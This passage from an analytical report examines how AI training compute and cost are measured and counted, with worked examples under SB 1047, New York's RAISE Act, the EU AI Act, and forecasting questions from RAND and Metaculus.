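| Final run, value lost by year-old chips | 56 |
| Final run, value lost by new chips | 77 |
| Final run, rental at $1.40 an hour | 97 |
| Final run, rental at $2 an hour | 139 |
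| All compute for the model, value lost by new chips | 169 |
| All compute for the model and staff, value lost by new chips | 281 |
| Purchase of all the chips | 3,000 |

Work outside the final run can take a much larger share of spending than a factor of 2.2 suggests. Denain and Wu compare what three companies spent on research and development compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. For OpenAI, they use Epoch AI's earlier estimate of its 2024 cloud spending. The other two, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu convert the estimated FLOP of each released model into dollars and match a year of spending to the models released about a quarter later.

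| Company | R&D compute spending in about a year | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

A share of 9.6% means total spending was about ten times the cost of the final runs. The ratio is higher than in the older study partly because it covers a company's entire research programme, including basic research and models it never released. The ratio also compares dollars rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the ratio in FLOP is probably smaller. The shares are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million.

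Still, whether the two Chinese companies would meet a $100 million threshold depends on which spending is counted. Each spent more than that on research compute in a year, but MiniMax's final runs cost only about $32 million in total, and Z.ai's about $27 million. If the count covers all of a company's compute, including what its customers use, $100 million hardly distinguishes between large developers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $100 million every 18 hours.

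The second invented developer, from the previous section, shows the effect within a single project. At the same 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP and $2 per chip-hour, its final run costs $97 million, everything that contributed to the model costs $146 million, and development as a whole costs $208 million. If all development counts, the project passes $100 million a tenth of the way through pre-training, because experiments, an abandoned run and data generation have already cost $90 million.

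### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The best-known training cost of recent years covers only the final training run. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Pre-training accounts for $5.328 million of this, post-training for only $10,000, and extending the length of text the model can handle for the rest.

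DeepSeek's researchers state that the figure excludes earlier research and the small experiments on designs, algorithms and data. But they also call it "our total training costs", and comparisons can easily omit the exclusion. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, compares DeepSeek's $5–6 million with about $100 million for GPT-4o, without explaining in the comparison what either figure covers. A table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists the DeepSeek figure in the same column as MiniMax-M1's $0.53 million, which it labels as the cost of the reinforcement learning stage alone.

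The number of chip-hours is less open to dispute than the price per hour. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to predict about 2.5 million hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. But its cost estimate of $2.9 million is about half of DeepSeek's, mainly because its implied price is only about $1.16 per chip-hour.

If DeepSeek's final run had taken the same share of research compute as at the three companies above, its total research compute would have cost between $25 million and $58 million, excluding staff costs. This estimate is only illustrative because those shares cover a year's work on several models. The published $5.6 million is a reasonable figure for the rental cost of the final run, but it would be a poor basis for a forecasting question about the cost of developing a model.

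### SB 1047 and the price at the start of training

The cost test was a late addition to SB 1047. An earlier draft covered any model trained with at least 10^26 operations, and any model expected to be as capable as one trained with that much compute in 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that an amendment dropped the capability alternative and required models to meet a $100 million cost threshold as well as the compute threshold. According to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, legislators intended the cost test to exclude models developed by small companies.

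Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the developer would have calculated the cost from "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". This method treats companies that own chips and companies that rent them alike, and it ignores private discounts. A developer that had reserved chips at $1.40 an hour while the market average was $2 would have paid $97 million for 10^26 FLOP, but the run would have counted as costing $139 million under the bill.

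The amendment had first set the assessment "at the time of training", which could have meant any day of a run that lasted months. Changing this to the start of training gave developers a price they could know beforehand, which mattered because some of the bill's duties applied before training. The prices a company actually paid would be easy to find in its accounts, but the company could influence them, for instance by renting chips cheaply from an affiliate.

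The bill did not specify which chips, cloud companies or contract lengths belonged in the average. Cloud prices are negotiable. When Cottier and colleagues asked providers for quotes, they found that actual prices could be substantially lower than listed ones, and judged the price for a three-year commitment to be usually the closest match. The bill left the assessment to the developer as long as it was reasonable, so a developer near the threshold could have chosen the lowest average it could defend.

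At 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million if each chip-hour costs $1.44. At higher prices, any run that passes 10^26 FLOP also costs more than $100 million, so the cost test excludes no runs. At lower prices, a run can pass 10^26 FLOP and still fall below the cost threshold. At $1 an hour, for instance, a developer could use up to 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP without being covered.

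Cheaper computing would therefore have let a developer use more compute without being covered. If the price of an operation fell at the rate that Cottier and colleagues use for the value of chips, a run that costs $139 million today would cost $100 million in about a year. Rental prices need not fall that fast, and those that Cottier and colleagues collected were fairly stable. But the bill also raised the $100 million threshold in line with consumer prices each year from 2026, which would have let developers use still more compute without being covered.

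Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but not the dollar amount. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the pending bill, noted that the legislature might have to change the cost threshold if training a model with 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and such models proved capable of causing critical harm.

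The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. In the invented example, that many operations would take 21 million chip-hours, so the cost condition would exclude models only at prices below $0.48 an hour. At $2 an hour, any model that met the compute condition would also meet the cost condition.

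Penalties used a different pricing date. For some violations, the state could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the training compute the first time and up to 30% after that, at average cloud prices "at the time of training". For the run valued at $139 million, the first penalty could have reached about $13.9 million if the price stayed at $2. The governor vetoed the bill, so the meaning of "average" and the two pricing dates were never tested.

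### The RAISE Act's tests for a model and for a company

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, limits "compute cost" to the final training run. The developer calculates it from average published prices of cloud compute in the United States at the start of training. Privately negotiated discounts therefore don't count, although cloud companies publish different prices for different lengths of contract.

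A model counted as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and its compute cost exceeded $100 million. A smaller model distilled from a frontier model also counted if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million, with no minimum number of operations. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million would buy only about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP on the hypothetical developer's chips. A distilled model that cost as much to train as DeepSeek-V3 would have been covered.

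New York's cost test was restricted to the final run, but its compute test was not. The second invented developer used 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP on everything that contributed to its model, but its final run cost only $97 million at $2 an hour. If New York had counted all contributing operations toward the compute test, the model would have met that test but not the cost test. SB 1047 applied both tests to the same computing, so if all contributing operations had counted, the model would have cost $146 million and been covered.

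The act's main duties applied to a "large developer", defined as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on the compute for training frontier models. For most companies the second condition was redundant, because a single frontier model trained without distillation already cost more than $100 million by definition. It mattered only for companies whose frontier models were all distilled. A company that distilled its competitors' models at $6 million each would have become a large developer with its seventeenth model, which would have brought its total spending to $102 million.

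These cost thresholds never took effect. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, she and legislative leaders had already agreed to replace them with a revenue requirement of $500 million, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The amendment followed in March 2026 and was meant to align the act with California's SB 53, passed in 2025, which JD Supra describes as the framework for the New York law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that both states use the same revenue threshold, measured over the previous calendar year.

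A revenue threshold serves much the same purpose as the old cost test. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed one for SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller startups. A company's accounts show its annual revenue, whereas a cost test requires someone to decide what a chip-hour was worth on the day a run began. But revenue is a poor guide to how much a company spends on training. A new developer with billions of dollars from investors and few customers could pay for a very large run while its revenue stayed below $500 million.

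### When a run goes over budget

A developer can start a run expecting to stay below the cost threshold and discover partway through that it will exceed it. Suppose the market price is $1.40 per chip-hour when training starts, and the developer plans a run of 70 million chip-hours. It expects to perform 1.008 × 10^26 FLOP at a cost of $98 million, which would pass the compute threshold but not the cost threshold. But network faults reduce utilisation from 40% to 35%, so the same number of operations takes 80 million chip-hours and costs $112 million. With 100,000 chips, the cost passes $100 million on day 30, and the operations pass 10^26 on day 34, the last day of the run.

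Under SB 1047 the price would have stayed at $1.40, but the amount of computing could still have grown. The model in this example would probably have become covered on day 34, too late for the developer to meet the duties that applied before training. The developer could have argued, however, that its reasonable assessment at the start determined whether the model was covered.

A rise in the market price has a different effect. If the price rose from $1.40 to $2 per chip-hour in the middle of the original run of 70 million chip-hours, the cost would remain $98 million under a rule that uses the price at the start. Under a rule that uses the price at the end, the whole run would cost $140 million, and the model would become covered even though training had gone to plan. Under a rule based on prices as paid, the cost would depend on whether the developer had fixed its price by contract.

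Overruns caused less difficulty under the original RAISE Act because a large developer had to meet its main duties before deploying a model, by which time the cost of the final run was known. A rule that imposes duties before training needs to cover overruns explicitly. It could require developers to update their cost forecasts during the run and give them a fixed period to comply once the expected cost exceeds the threshold.

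## Writing a forecasting question and resolving it

The people who resolve a forecasting question (declare its outcome) usually have only public sources, so they often date a model by its publication, even when the question's title is about training. When a training run falls close to the deadline, the title and the resolution criteria can lead to opposite answers.

### RAND's question about 10^27 FLOP

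On the public forecasting site run by the American research organisation RAND, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) concerns models trained with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 1, 2027. Forecasters give separate probabilities for US and non-US developers, and both answers can be yes. In mid-December 2025, the consensus in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was 81% for a US developer and 55% for a non-US one.

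The question's title uses the word "train", but the model must also be published on or before May 31, 2027, so this is a final-model definition dated by publication. A developer's direct statement about training compute takes precedence over an estimate from Epoch AI. If there is no such statement and Epoch AI has stopped producing estimates, RAND's staff will consult experts or other research organisations.

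Under the question's criteria, RAND waits for Epoch AI's estimate if a developer releases a model without a compute figure. If the model qualifies, the question resolves as of the model's publication date, and RAND does not score forecasts made after that date. If new information shows that a model published before the question opened on September 17, 2025, had used 10^27 FLOP, RAND voids the question.

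| What happens | Result under RAND's criteria |
|---|---|
| A run passes 10^27 FLOP in March 2027 and the model comes out in May | Yes |
| A run passes 10^27 FLOP in March 2027 and the model comes out in July | No |
| A run passes 10^27 FLOP in August 2025 and the model comes out in October 2025 | Yes |
| A model comes out in May 2027 and Epoch AI first estimates its compute in August | Yes, as of May |
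| New evidence shows that a model published in July 2025 used 10^27 FLOP | Void |
| A run passes 10^27 FLOP but the developer never announces or releases the model | No |

A run can therefore count even if it ended before the question opened, and a run that passes 10^27 FLOP well before the deadline may not count. If developers take three months from the end of training to release, the question in effect covers runs that end between mid-June 2025 and the end of February 2027.

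"Publication date" is ambiguous. RAND takes the term from Epoch AI, which defines it in its database as the date a model was published, announced or released. If a developer announces a model on May 25 and opens access on June 5, both dates fit the definition, but only May 25 meets RAND's deadline. Epoch AI enters the 15th when it knows only the month, and July 1 when it knows only the year. A model released in February 2027 would therefore miss the deadline by a month if Epoch AI knew only the year.

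An announcement can also come before the model is finished. Epoch AI included Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth in a list of models above 10^25 FLOP while Meta was still training it, and marked the estimate as preliminary. A similar entry in spring 2027 could give an unfinished model a publication date before RAND's deadline. RAND could still exclude the model because the criteria require that it "has been trained" with the necessary compute, but forecasters would have reason to argue about whether it counts.

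### Developers' figures and outside estimates

It makes sense for RAND to put developers' statements first, because developers know their own totals best. But the criteria don't specify which operations a developer should count. Suppose a company does the same work as the second invented developer at ten times the scale. It could truthfully report 7 × 10^26 FLOP for the final training run, 1.05 × 10^27 for everything that contributed to the model, or 1.5 × 10^27 for all development. Epoch AI counts pre-training and fine-tuning, which would come to about 8 × 10^26. The answer is no if the company says nothing, and probably yes if it publishes either of the two larger figures.

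Developers also make statements about training compute that give no total. The American company Inflection said that its model Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI listed the model at 10^25 FLOP instead, because it assumed that the model had used at least as much compute as Inflection-2, a weaker model for which Inflection had reported 10^25. If a question had used RAND's ranking and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the answer would have depended on whether "40% of GPT-4" counted as a direct statement about training compute.

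Outside estimates can be very imprecise. Epoch AI describes its "Confident" records as accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" ones within a factor of 30. RAND ignores these ratings, so a speculative estimate of 1.1 × 10^27 would resolve the question as "yes", even though the true figure could be as low as 3.7 × 10^25.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 shows the problem at a lower threshold. Epoch AI listed it at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP but thought anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 was probable. RAND's approach would count the model as above 10^26. A good argument for this approach is that few questions would resolve if RAND waited for certainty. The drawback is that forecasters have to predict Epoch AI's central estimate as well as the developer's training run.

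Epoch AI's database has a training compute figure for only 38% of its models. Epoch AI usually adds major models within two weeks of release, but an entry may lack a compute figure, as 8 of the 33 did on the list of models above 10^25. RAND's fallback applies if Epoch AI stops providing estimates, but it is less clear what happens if Epoch AI continues and leaves one important model blank. RAND also sets no date to stop waiting for an estimate, so the question could remain unresolved long after June 2027.

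GPT-6 Astra could become such a case, because outsiders don't know how long its training run lasted. If each of the reported 100,000 chips averaged 10^15 FLOP per second, the run would have reached 10^27 FLOP after 116 days. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run.

### Retroactive closing and voiding

RAND doesn't score forecasts made after a qualifying model's publication date, which is a form of retroactive closing. This stops forecasters from collecting easy points while they wait for an estimate, but it also gives them a reason to enter a forecast they don't believe.

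Suppose a developer releases a large model in March 2027 and does not disclose its compute. A forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that it used at least 10^27 FLOP. If it did not, she sees a 30% chance that another model will qualify before the deadline. Her probability that the question will resolve "yes" is

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 72%.

But if the March model qualifies, RAND will discard the forecast she makes after its release, so that forecast affects her score only if the model does not qualify. In that case the chance of a "yes" is 30%, so entering 30% gives her the best expected score. If many forecasters work this out, the crowd's probability may fall just after the evidence for a "yes" has become stronger.

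Voiding makes the question depend on old models too. When the question opened, Grok 4 had the largest estimate, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Even a "Confident" record can be wrong by a factor of three. If Epoch AI doubled its estimate for Grok 4, the model would reach the 10^27 FLOP threshold and RAND would void the question, no matter how many newer models had passed the threshold by then. The 81% for a US developer is therefore conditional on no earlier model qualifying.

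### Metaculus and the wording of titles

The forecasting website Metaculus has asked about compute in several ways. Its question *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) concerns the most compute used in training "an AI experiment" by various dates. A petaFLOPS-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. "Experiment" is broader than "model", and on a plain reading it includes a run that the developer abandoned or kept secret. The title alone therefore suggests a first-crossing definition.

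Metaculus's recorded results for this question include 13,500, 31,700 and 321,000 petaFLOPS-days, or about 1.2 × 10^24, 2.7 × 10^24 and 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Three significant digits suggest more certainty than the evidence allows. None of the 33 models in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has an estimate of 2.8 × 10^25, so Metaculus must have used another source or an estimate different from those listed. The estimates for GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) and Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5.0 × 10^25) fall on either side of that figure, and Epoch AI rates both as low-precision.

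The word "estimated" makes Metaculus' *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP)* (2022) easier to resolve. The question concerns large training runs, and a secret run doesn't affect the answer until someone publishes an estimate of its computation. Forecasters then have to predict both how computing will grow and whether companies or researchers will be willing to publish figures.

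For cost, the equivalent is Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, which resolved at $178 million for one year, against a median forecast of $128 million. The upper limit on forecasts is a practical difficulty with such questions. Here, forecasters could not place values above $1 billion precisely, and the median for the last year had reached that limit. The title also doesn't specify how to value the chips, and that choice alone changed the cost of the first invented developer's final run from $56 million to $139 million.

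In Metaculus' *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model* (2023), 14 forecasters predicted when a Chinese developer would use at least 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which the title describes as about 10% of GPT-4. Their median was July 3, 2024, and Metaculus resolved the question as May 28, 2024. But Epoch AI lists a Chinese model, GLM-4 (0116), with a high-precision estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly six times the threshold. If the label refers to January 16, 2024, a final-model definition gives a date at least four months before the one Metaculus used, and a first-crossing definition gives an even earlier one. The comparison to GPT-4 could also cause trouble, because a new estimate for GPT-4 would change what "10%" means but not the number in the title.

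Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) used a different kind of event, a government finding that a model had passed 10^26 FLOP before 2026. The community put the chance at 90%. Metaculus annulled the question (cancelled it without an answer) on January 20, 2025, the day President Trump revoked the executive order that set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Given the matching dates, the revocation was likely the reason, since it removed the government's obvious way of establishing the fact. The government could in principle still have made such a finding by other means in 2025, so the question could also have resolved "no" at the end of the year.

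A month after the annulment, xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The forecasters may well have been right about the technology, but their question depended on an official source that disappeared. Metaculus' *Amplified forecasting* depended on an even narrower source, one person's informed prediction of the largest training run before 2030, and resolved as "ambiguous". Questions that depend on a single source need a substitute, such as the one RAND provides for in case Epoch AI stops publishing estimates.

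In the titles of its questions on general AI, Metaculus asks more explicitly when the first such system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". All three events must have happened, so the last one determines the date. If a company builds and tests a system in secret, the date is the day it tells the public. If outsiders carry out the decisive test after the launch, the date is later. A system can be "publicly announced" before it is released, because a company can publish a model's benchmark results without releasing the model.

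### First dates and running maximums

Metaculus asks about the largest amount of compute by a given date, whereas the title of RAND's question is about whether a model will reach a given amount by a deadline. The two kinds of question are mathematically equivalent if they use the same dates and figures.

Suppose each model *i* has a date *dᵢ* and a training compute of *cᵢ*. Let *T(x)* be the earliest date of any model with at least *x* FLOP, and let *M(t)* be the largest compute of any model dated *t* or earlier. *M(t)* is a running maximum, meaning the record up to that time. Then

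*T(x)* ≤ *t* exactly when *M(t)* ≥ *x*.

The two sides are equivalent because each is true exactly when at least one model has *dᵢ* ≤ *t* and *cᵢ* ≥ *x*.

The two statements must therefore be equally probable. If there is an 81% chance that a US developer will publish a 10^27 FLOP model by May 31, 2027, there is an 81% chance that the largest US model published by then will have at least 10^27 FLOP. A median forecast below 10^27 for that maximum would contradict the 81%. RAND's two probabilities imply at least an 81% chance that some developer in the world will publish such a model, and 91% if the US and non-US outcomes are independent. The outcomes probably aren't independent, because the same chips and research affect both.

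The two questions are not equivalent if one dates models by training and the other by release. Suppose no rival is near 10^26 FLOP on day 100 of the first invented run. The maximum compute of any model, dated by training, is already 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, but the first release above 10^26 FLOP is still 50 days away.

It can also give a date that is too early when a developer keeps training a model after release, as the third invented developer did. If a database pairs the model's original release date with its latest compute total, the first model past 10^26 FLOP appears to date from March, although no training run passed that level before July.

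### How lag and revisions change the answer

A delay before publication lowers the measured maximum because the largest published model is older than the largest trained one. If training compute grows by a factor of *g* a year and each record model comes out *L* years after its training, the published maximum is too low by a factor of *g^L*. With growth of 4.5 times a year and a lag of six months, the factor is

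4.5^0.5 ≈ 2.1.

Epoch AI's range for recent growth, 4 to 6 times a year, gives factors of 2.0 to 2.4. In the first invented case, 90 days pass between the end of pre-training and release, and growth of 4.5 times a year gives a factor of about 1.45 over that period.

The lag between crossing a compute threshold and releasing the model probably changed the verdict on one published projection. Before any model had a public estimate above 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI calculated that the top models would surpass that level in 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold each year. Grok-3 came out in February 2025, so the projection was wrong if judged by release date. But Epoch AI cites Grok-3 as an example of a training run that lasted about 100 days. If such a run used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP at a steady speed, it would have passed 10^26 on day 22. Even if xAI had trained the model until the end of February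 2025, it would have crossed the threshold in mid-December 2024.

Errors in estimates can matter more than the lag. If the trend is growth of 4.5 times a year, an error by a factor of *f* shifts the apparent date of a crossing by ln *f* ÷ ln 4.5 years. The shift is almost 9 months for a factor of 3, the limit for Epoch AI's "Confident" records. It is about 18 months for a factor of 10 and 27 months for a factor of 30. A question about the exact month of a crossing therefore makes little sense unless developers publish their own figures.

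The true maximum for training compute can only rise over time, but the published maximum for past months falls if Epoch AI lowers its estimate for the record model. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg charts the running maximum from Epoch AI's database by month of publication and warns that recent months may change. So a question that closes in May and resolves in August needs to specify which month's version of the database decides it.

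The database's definitions can change while a question is open. Epoch AI has redefined its confidence ratings in terms of 90% confidence intervals and rewritten its guidance on estimating compute. RAND's question does not depend on the ratings, but one that excluded "Speculative" estimates would, and a redefinition could move a model in or out of that category without any new information about the model.

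Secrecy is harder to correct for than delay because nobody knows how much data is missing. Epoch AI thinks the largest models at any time are likely to become public. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows how an exception could arise, although people know that model exists. If the largest training run goes unreported, every published maximum is too low until a released model exceeds it.

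### How many models will pass a threshold?

Some forecasts predict how many models will exceed a threshold. In May 2025, Epoch AI's median projection was 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. Here "by 2026" must mean by the start of 2026, because the projection for the end of that year is about 30.

To get these numbers, Epoch AI first projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip performance per dollar and run length. It then projected the number of notable models each year and distributed their sizes below that of the largest run, roughly following the historical pattern. For the start of 2027, a conservative scenario gave about 10 models above 10^26 and an aggressive one about 80.

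*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) also relies mainly on Epoch AI's data, but leaves out models from 2024 because many were not yet in the database. It forecasts 7 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2025 and 24 by the end of 2026, of which 2 would be above 10^27. The two forecasts are fairly close, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they share data.

The number of known models falls short of both forecasts. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has only two models with estimates above 10^26, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Grok 4 would be a third if it had a large training run of its own. Between four and seven more would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to match the forecasts. Another eight models on the list had no compute figure, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some of them may also have exceeded 10^26.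 How much of the shortfall comes from smaller training runs and how much from secrecy can't be determined from public figures.

A difference of this size would not be unusual. When Epoch AI tested its method on older data, its two-year predictions were off by about 5 models on average across four high thresholds.

The evidence is clearer for the largest training runs. The largest known run was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP when RAND opened its question in September 2025, and still was a year later. At growth of five times a year, the record would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The forecast of two models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026 could still come true, particularly if late estimates put GPT-6 Astra or another recent model above that threshold, but Epoch AI had listed none by September 2026.

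A count also depends on what makes two models different. Epoch AI's projection counts distinct large training runs, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. A question that counted every released version would resolve to a higher number.

The definition of "notable" also changes. Epoch AI's 2025 criteria included 1,000 citations, which it has since raised to 5,000. This hardly affects counts of models above 10^26, where a model qualifies through its training cost, but it could greatly affect counts above 10^23. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely to be above that level and considered only 156 of them notable.

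### One question in two forms

The question "Will anyone train an AI model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027?" does not specify which operations count, whether an unfinished run is enough, or what has to happen before June. Even a person who knew the contents of every data centre would need these details to resolve it.

A first-crossing version could read: *Will the cumulative training compute of any one model pass 10^27 FLOP before June 1, 2027, whether or not its developer finishes or releases it?* It would need criteria like these:

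- The total includes all pre-training and post-training behind the model's current weights, with samples generated during reinforcement learning. It leaves out separate experiments and other synthetic data.
- The relevant date is the day on which the total passes 10^27. If the evidence gives only the start, the end and the final total, assume a constant speed.
- The evidence can be a developer's figure, a court or government document, or an Epoch AI estimate together with public training dates.
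- The question resolves on May 31, 2028, from evidence published by then. If there is none, the answer is "no".

A final-model version could read: *Will any developer release a model before June 1, 2027 whose training compute at release is at least 10^27 FLOP?* The same operations count, but the other criteria change:

- Release is the first day on which anyone outside the company can use or download that version, even if access is limited to a few partners. An announcement or a set of benchmark results is not enough.
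- The developer's own total decides if it covers the right operations. Otherwise, Epoch AI's central estimate on November 30, 2027 decides, whatever its confidence rating.
- If neither figure exists by that date, the answer is "no".

In both versions, models from before the question opened would count, so a higher estimate for Grok 4 would produce a "yes" instead of voiding the question. Forecasters could account for that possibility. To avoid the problem with retroactive closing, the platform could score only the forecasts that stand on a date fixed in advance, such as March 1, 2027. Metaculus already lists a "spot scoring time" for its questions.

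The final-model version also has a matching numerical question: "What will be the highest training compute at release of any model released before June 1, 2027?" Under the same criteria, the answer is at least 10^27 if and only if the yes-or-no question resolves "yes".

Suppose a run passes 10^27 FLOP in April 2027 and the developer releases the model in July. The final-model version resolves "no", while the first-crossing version resolves "yes" if enough about the run becomes public by the following May. A forecaster who is 90% sure that such a crossing will happen, but gives only a 50% chance that the evidence will appear in time, should enter 45%.

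## When the duty to notify begins in European Union law

The European Union can require a developer to report a threshold crossing, and the deadline depends on what the developer knows. A company that plans a large enough training run may have to notify the European Commission before the run begins. Forecasters have to wait until a developer or a research group publishes evidence of the crossing.

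### The presumption and the two-week deadline

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent. If a model's cumulative training compute exceeds the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities unless the developer shows otherwise.

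Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets this condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The first alternative is a first-crossing definition. The second starts the duty earlier, when the developer foresees the crossing, so it applies first in any training run that goes to plan.

In its guidelines, the European Commission expects companies to estimate a model's total compute before the large pre-training run starts, because they allocate their chips in advance. If the estimate meets the threshold, they should notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise, they must keep comparing actual and expected compute with the threshold for as long as they develop the model, even after release. A notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the company arrived at it.

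Suppose a smaller developer has 10,000 of the chips from the first invented run, which perform about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day. It plans to train a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, so it has nothing to report. On day 30, after pre-training, it decides to add 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning and starts immediately. It knows that the total will reach 1.1 × 10^25, so it has until day 44 to notify the Commission. But the model passes 10^25 on day 36, and the extra training ends on day 39. The company could therefore notify the Commission after training ends, although waiting two weeks for no reason would not be acting "without delay".

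The guidelines are less clear about estimates just below the threshold. The Commission says a notification may be necessary once a crossing is "reasonably likely", but its practical instructions depend only on whether the estimate meets the threshold. A developer that expects to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP, with the permitted error of 30%, could end up above the threshold, at 1.17 × 10^25. It could follow the instructions and wait, or decide that a crossing is reasonably likely and notify.

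### The invented run under the Act

The first invented developer plans to use 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 21 times the EU threshold, so it has no such doubt. On the Commission's reading, its obligations develop as follows.

| Day | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| -14 | The company decides on the run | The two weeks for notifying begin |
| 0 | Pre-training begins | Last day to notify |
| 3 | The run passes 10^25 FLOP | The duties for models with systemic risk begin |
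| 75 | Staff start using the model | The model may count as being on the market, depending on the use |
| 150 | The company releases the model in the EU | Technical documentation and a public summary of the training data are due |

The most demanding duties begin on day 3. The company must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. There is very little to evaluate on day 3, but the Commission allows companies to combine continuous measures with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions, so the company can do most of the testing later.

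A company cannot postpone these duties by failing to notify. If the Commission finds out, it can itself designate the model and fine the company, and the duties still date from day 3. By contrast, if the Commission designates a model because it considers the model's capabilities or impact equivalent, the duties begin only when it informs the company of the decision.

### Contesting the presumption

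A developer can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It has to support the argument with whatever it knows about the model's capabilities, which it can only forecast before training. The Commission suggests using benchmark results projected from smaller models. Erben and colleagues expect this to be difficult for a model that does not exist yet, but note that a developer could point to existing models with a similar design.

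Contesting the presumption does not suspend the duties. Suppose the invented developer sends its arguments on day 0 and the Commission decides on day 60. The duties apply from day 3 whatever the Commission decides. They continue if it rejects the arguments, and end on day 60, when the company learns of the decision, if it accepts them. The guidelines set no deadline for the decision, so a developer cannot know how long it will have to comply with duties that may prove unnecessary. An acceptance can also lapse, because the developer must notify again if the facts behind it change substantially.

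The invented developer's argument would probably fail. The Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and this developer's model used more than 40% as much compute as Grok 4, the largest known run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer of a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have a better case. That model would have used about a forty-fifth of Grok 4's compute, and the law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The Commission does not treat the level of those capabilities as fixed, so a model just over 10^25 FLOP becomes easier to defend as the leading models improve. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make a capable model safe, because the company would still have to maintain them.

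### Six points at which a developer could know

The Commission wants the estimate before the large pre-training run starts, but the Act does not specify exactly when a future crossing "becomes known". Erben and colleagues identify six points in a typical project when the regulator could expect a notification. They warn that companies' development processes are mostly secret and that the times are approximate.

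| Point | Time relative to the start of training | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before | The regulator has the most time to prepare | Compute is very uncertain |
| Design of the model | 1–3 months before | The developer can give basic specifications | Compute is still quite uncertain |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Small test runs make the estimate more reliable | The training method may still change |
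| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | The estimate is reliable and most of the compute is unspent | The regulator has little time to prepare |
| Start of training | Day 0 | The developer can measure actual use | It has already committed the resources |
| End of training | Typically 2–6 months after the start | The total is certain | It is too late for prevention |

They recommend the fourth point, when the developer has settled the design and committed its chips to the run. The short notice for the regulator may matter less than it appears from the table, because the regulator has no finished model to test until training ends. In the invented run, a notification on day 0 would arrive 60 days before pre-training ends, which is longer than the four weeks a regulator needs to prepare an evaluation in an example from Erben and colleagues.

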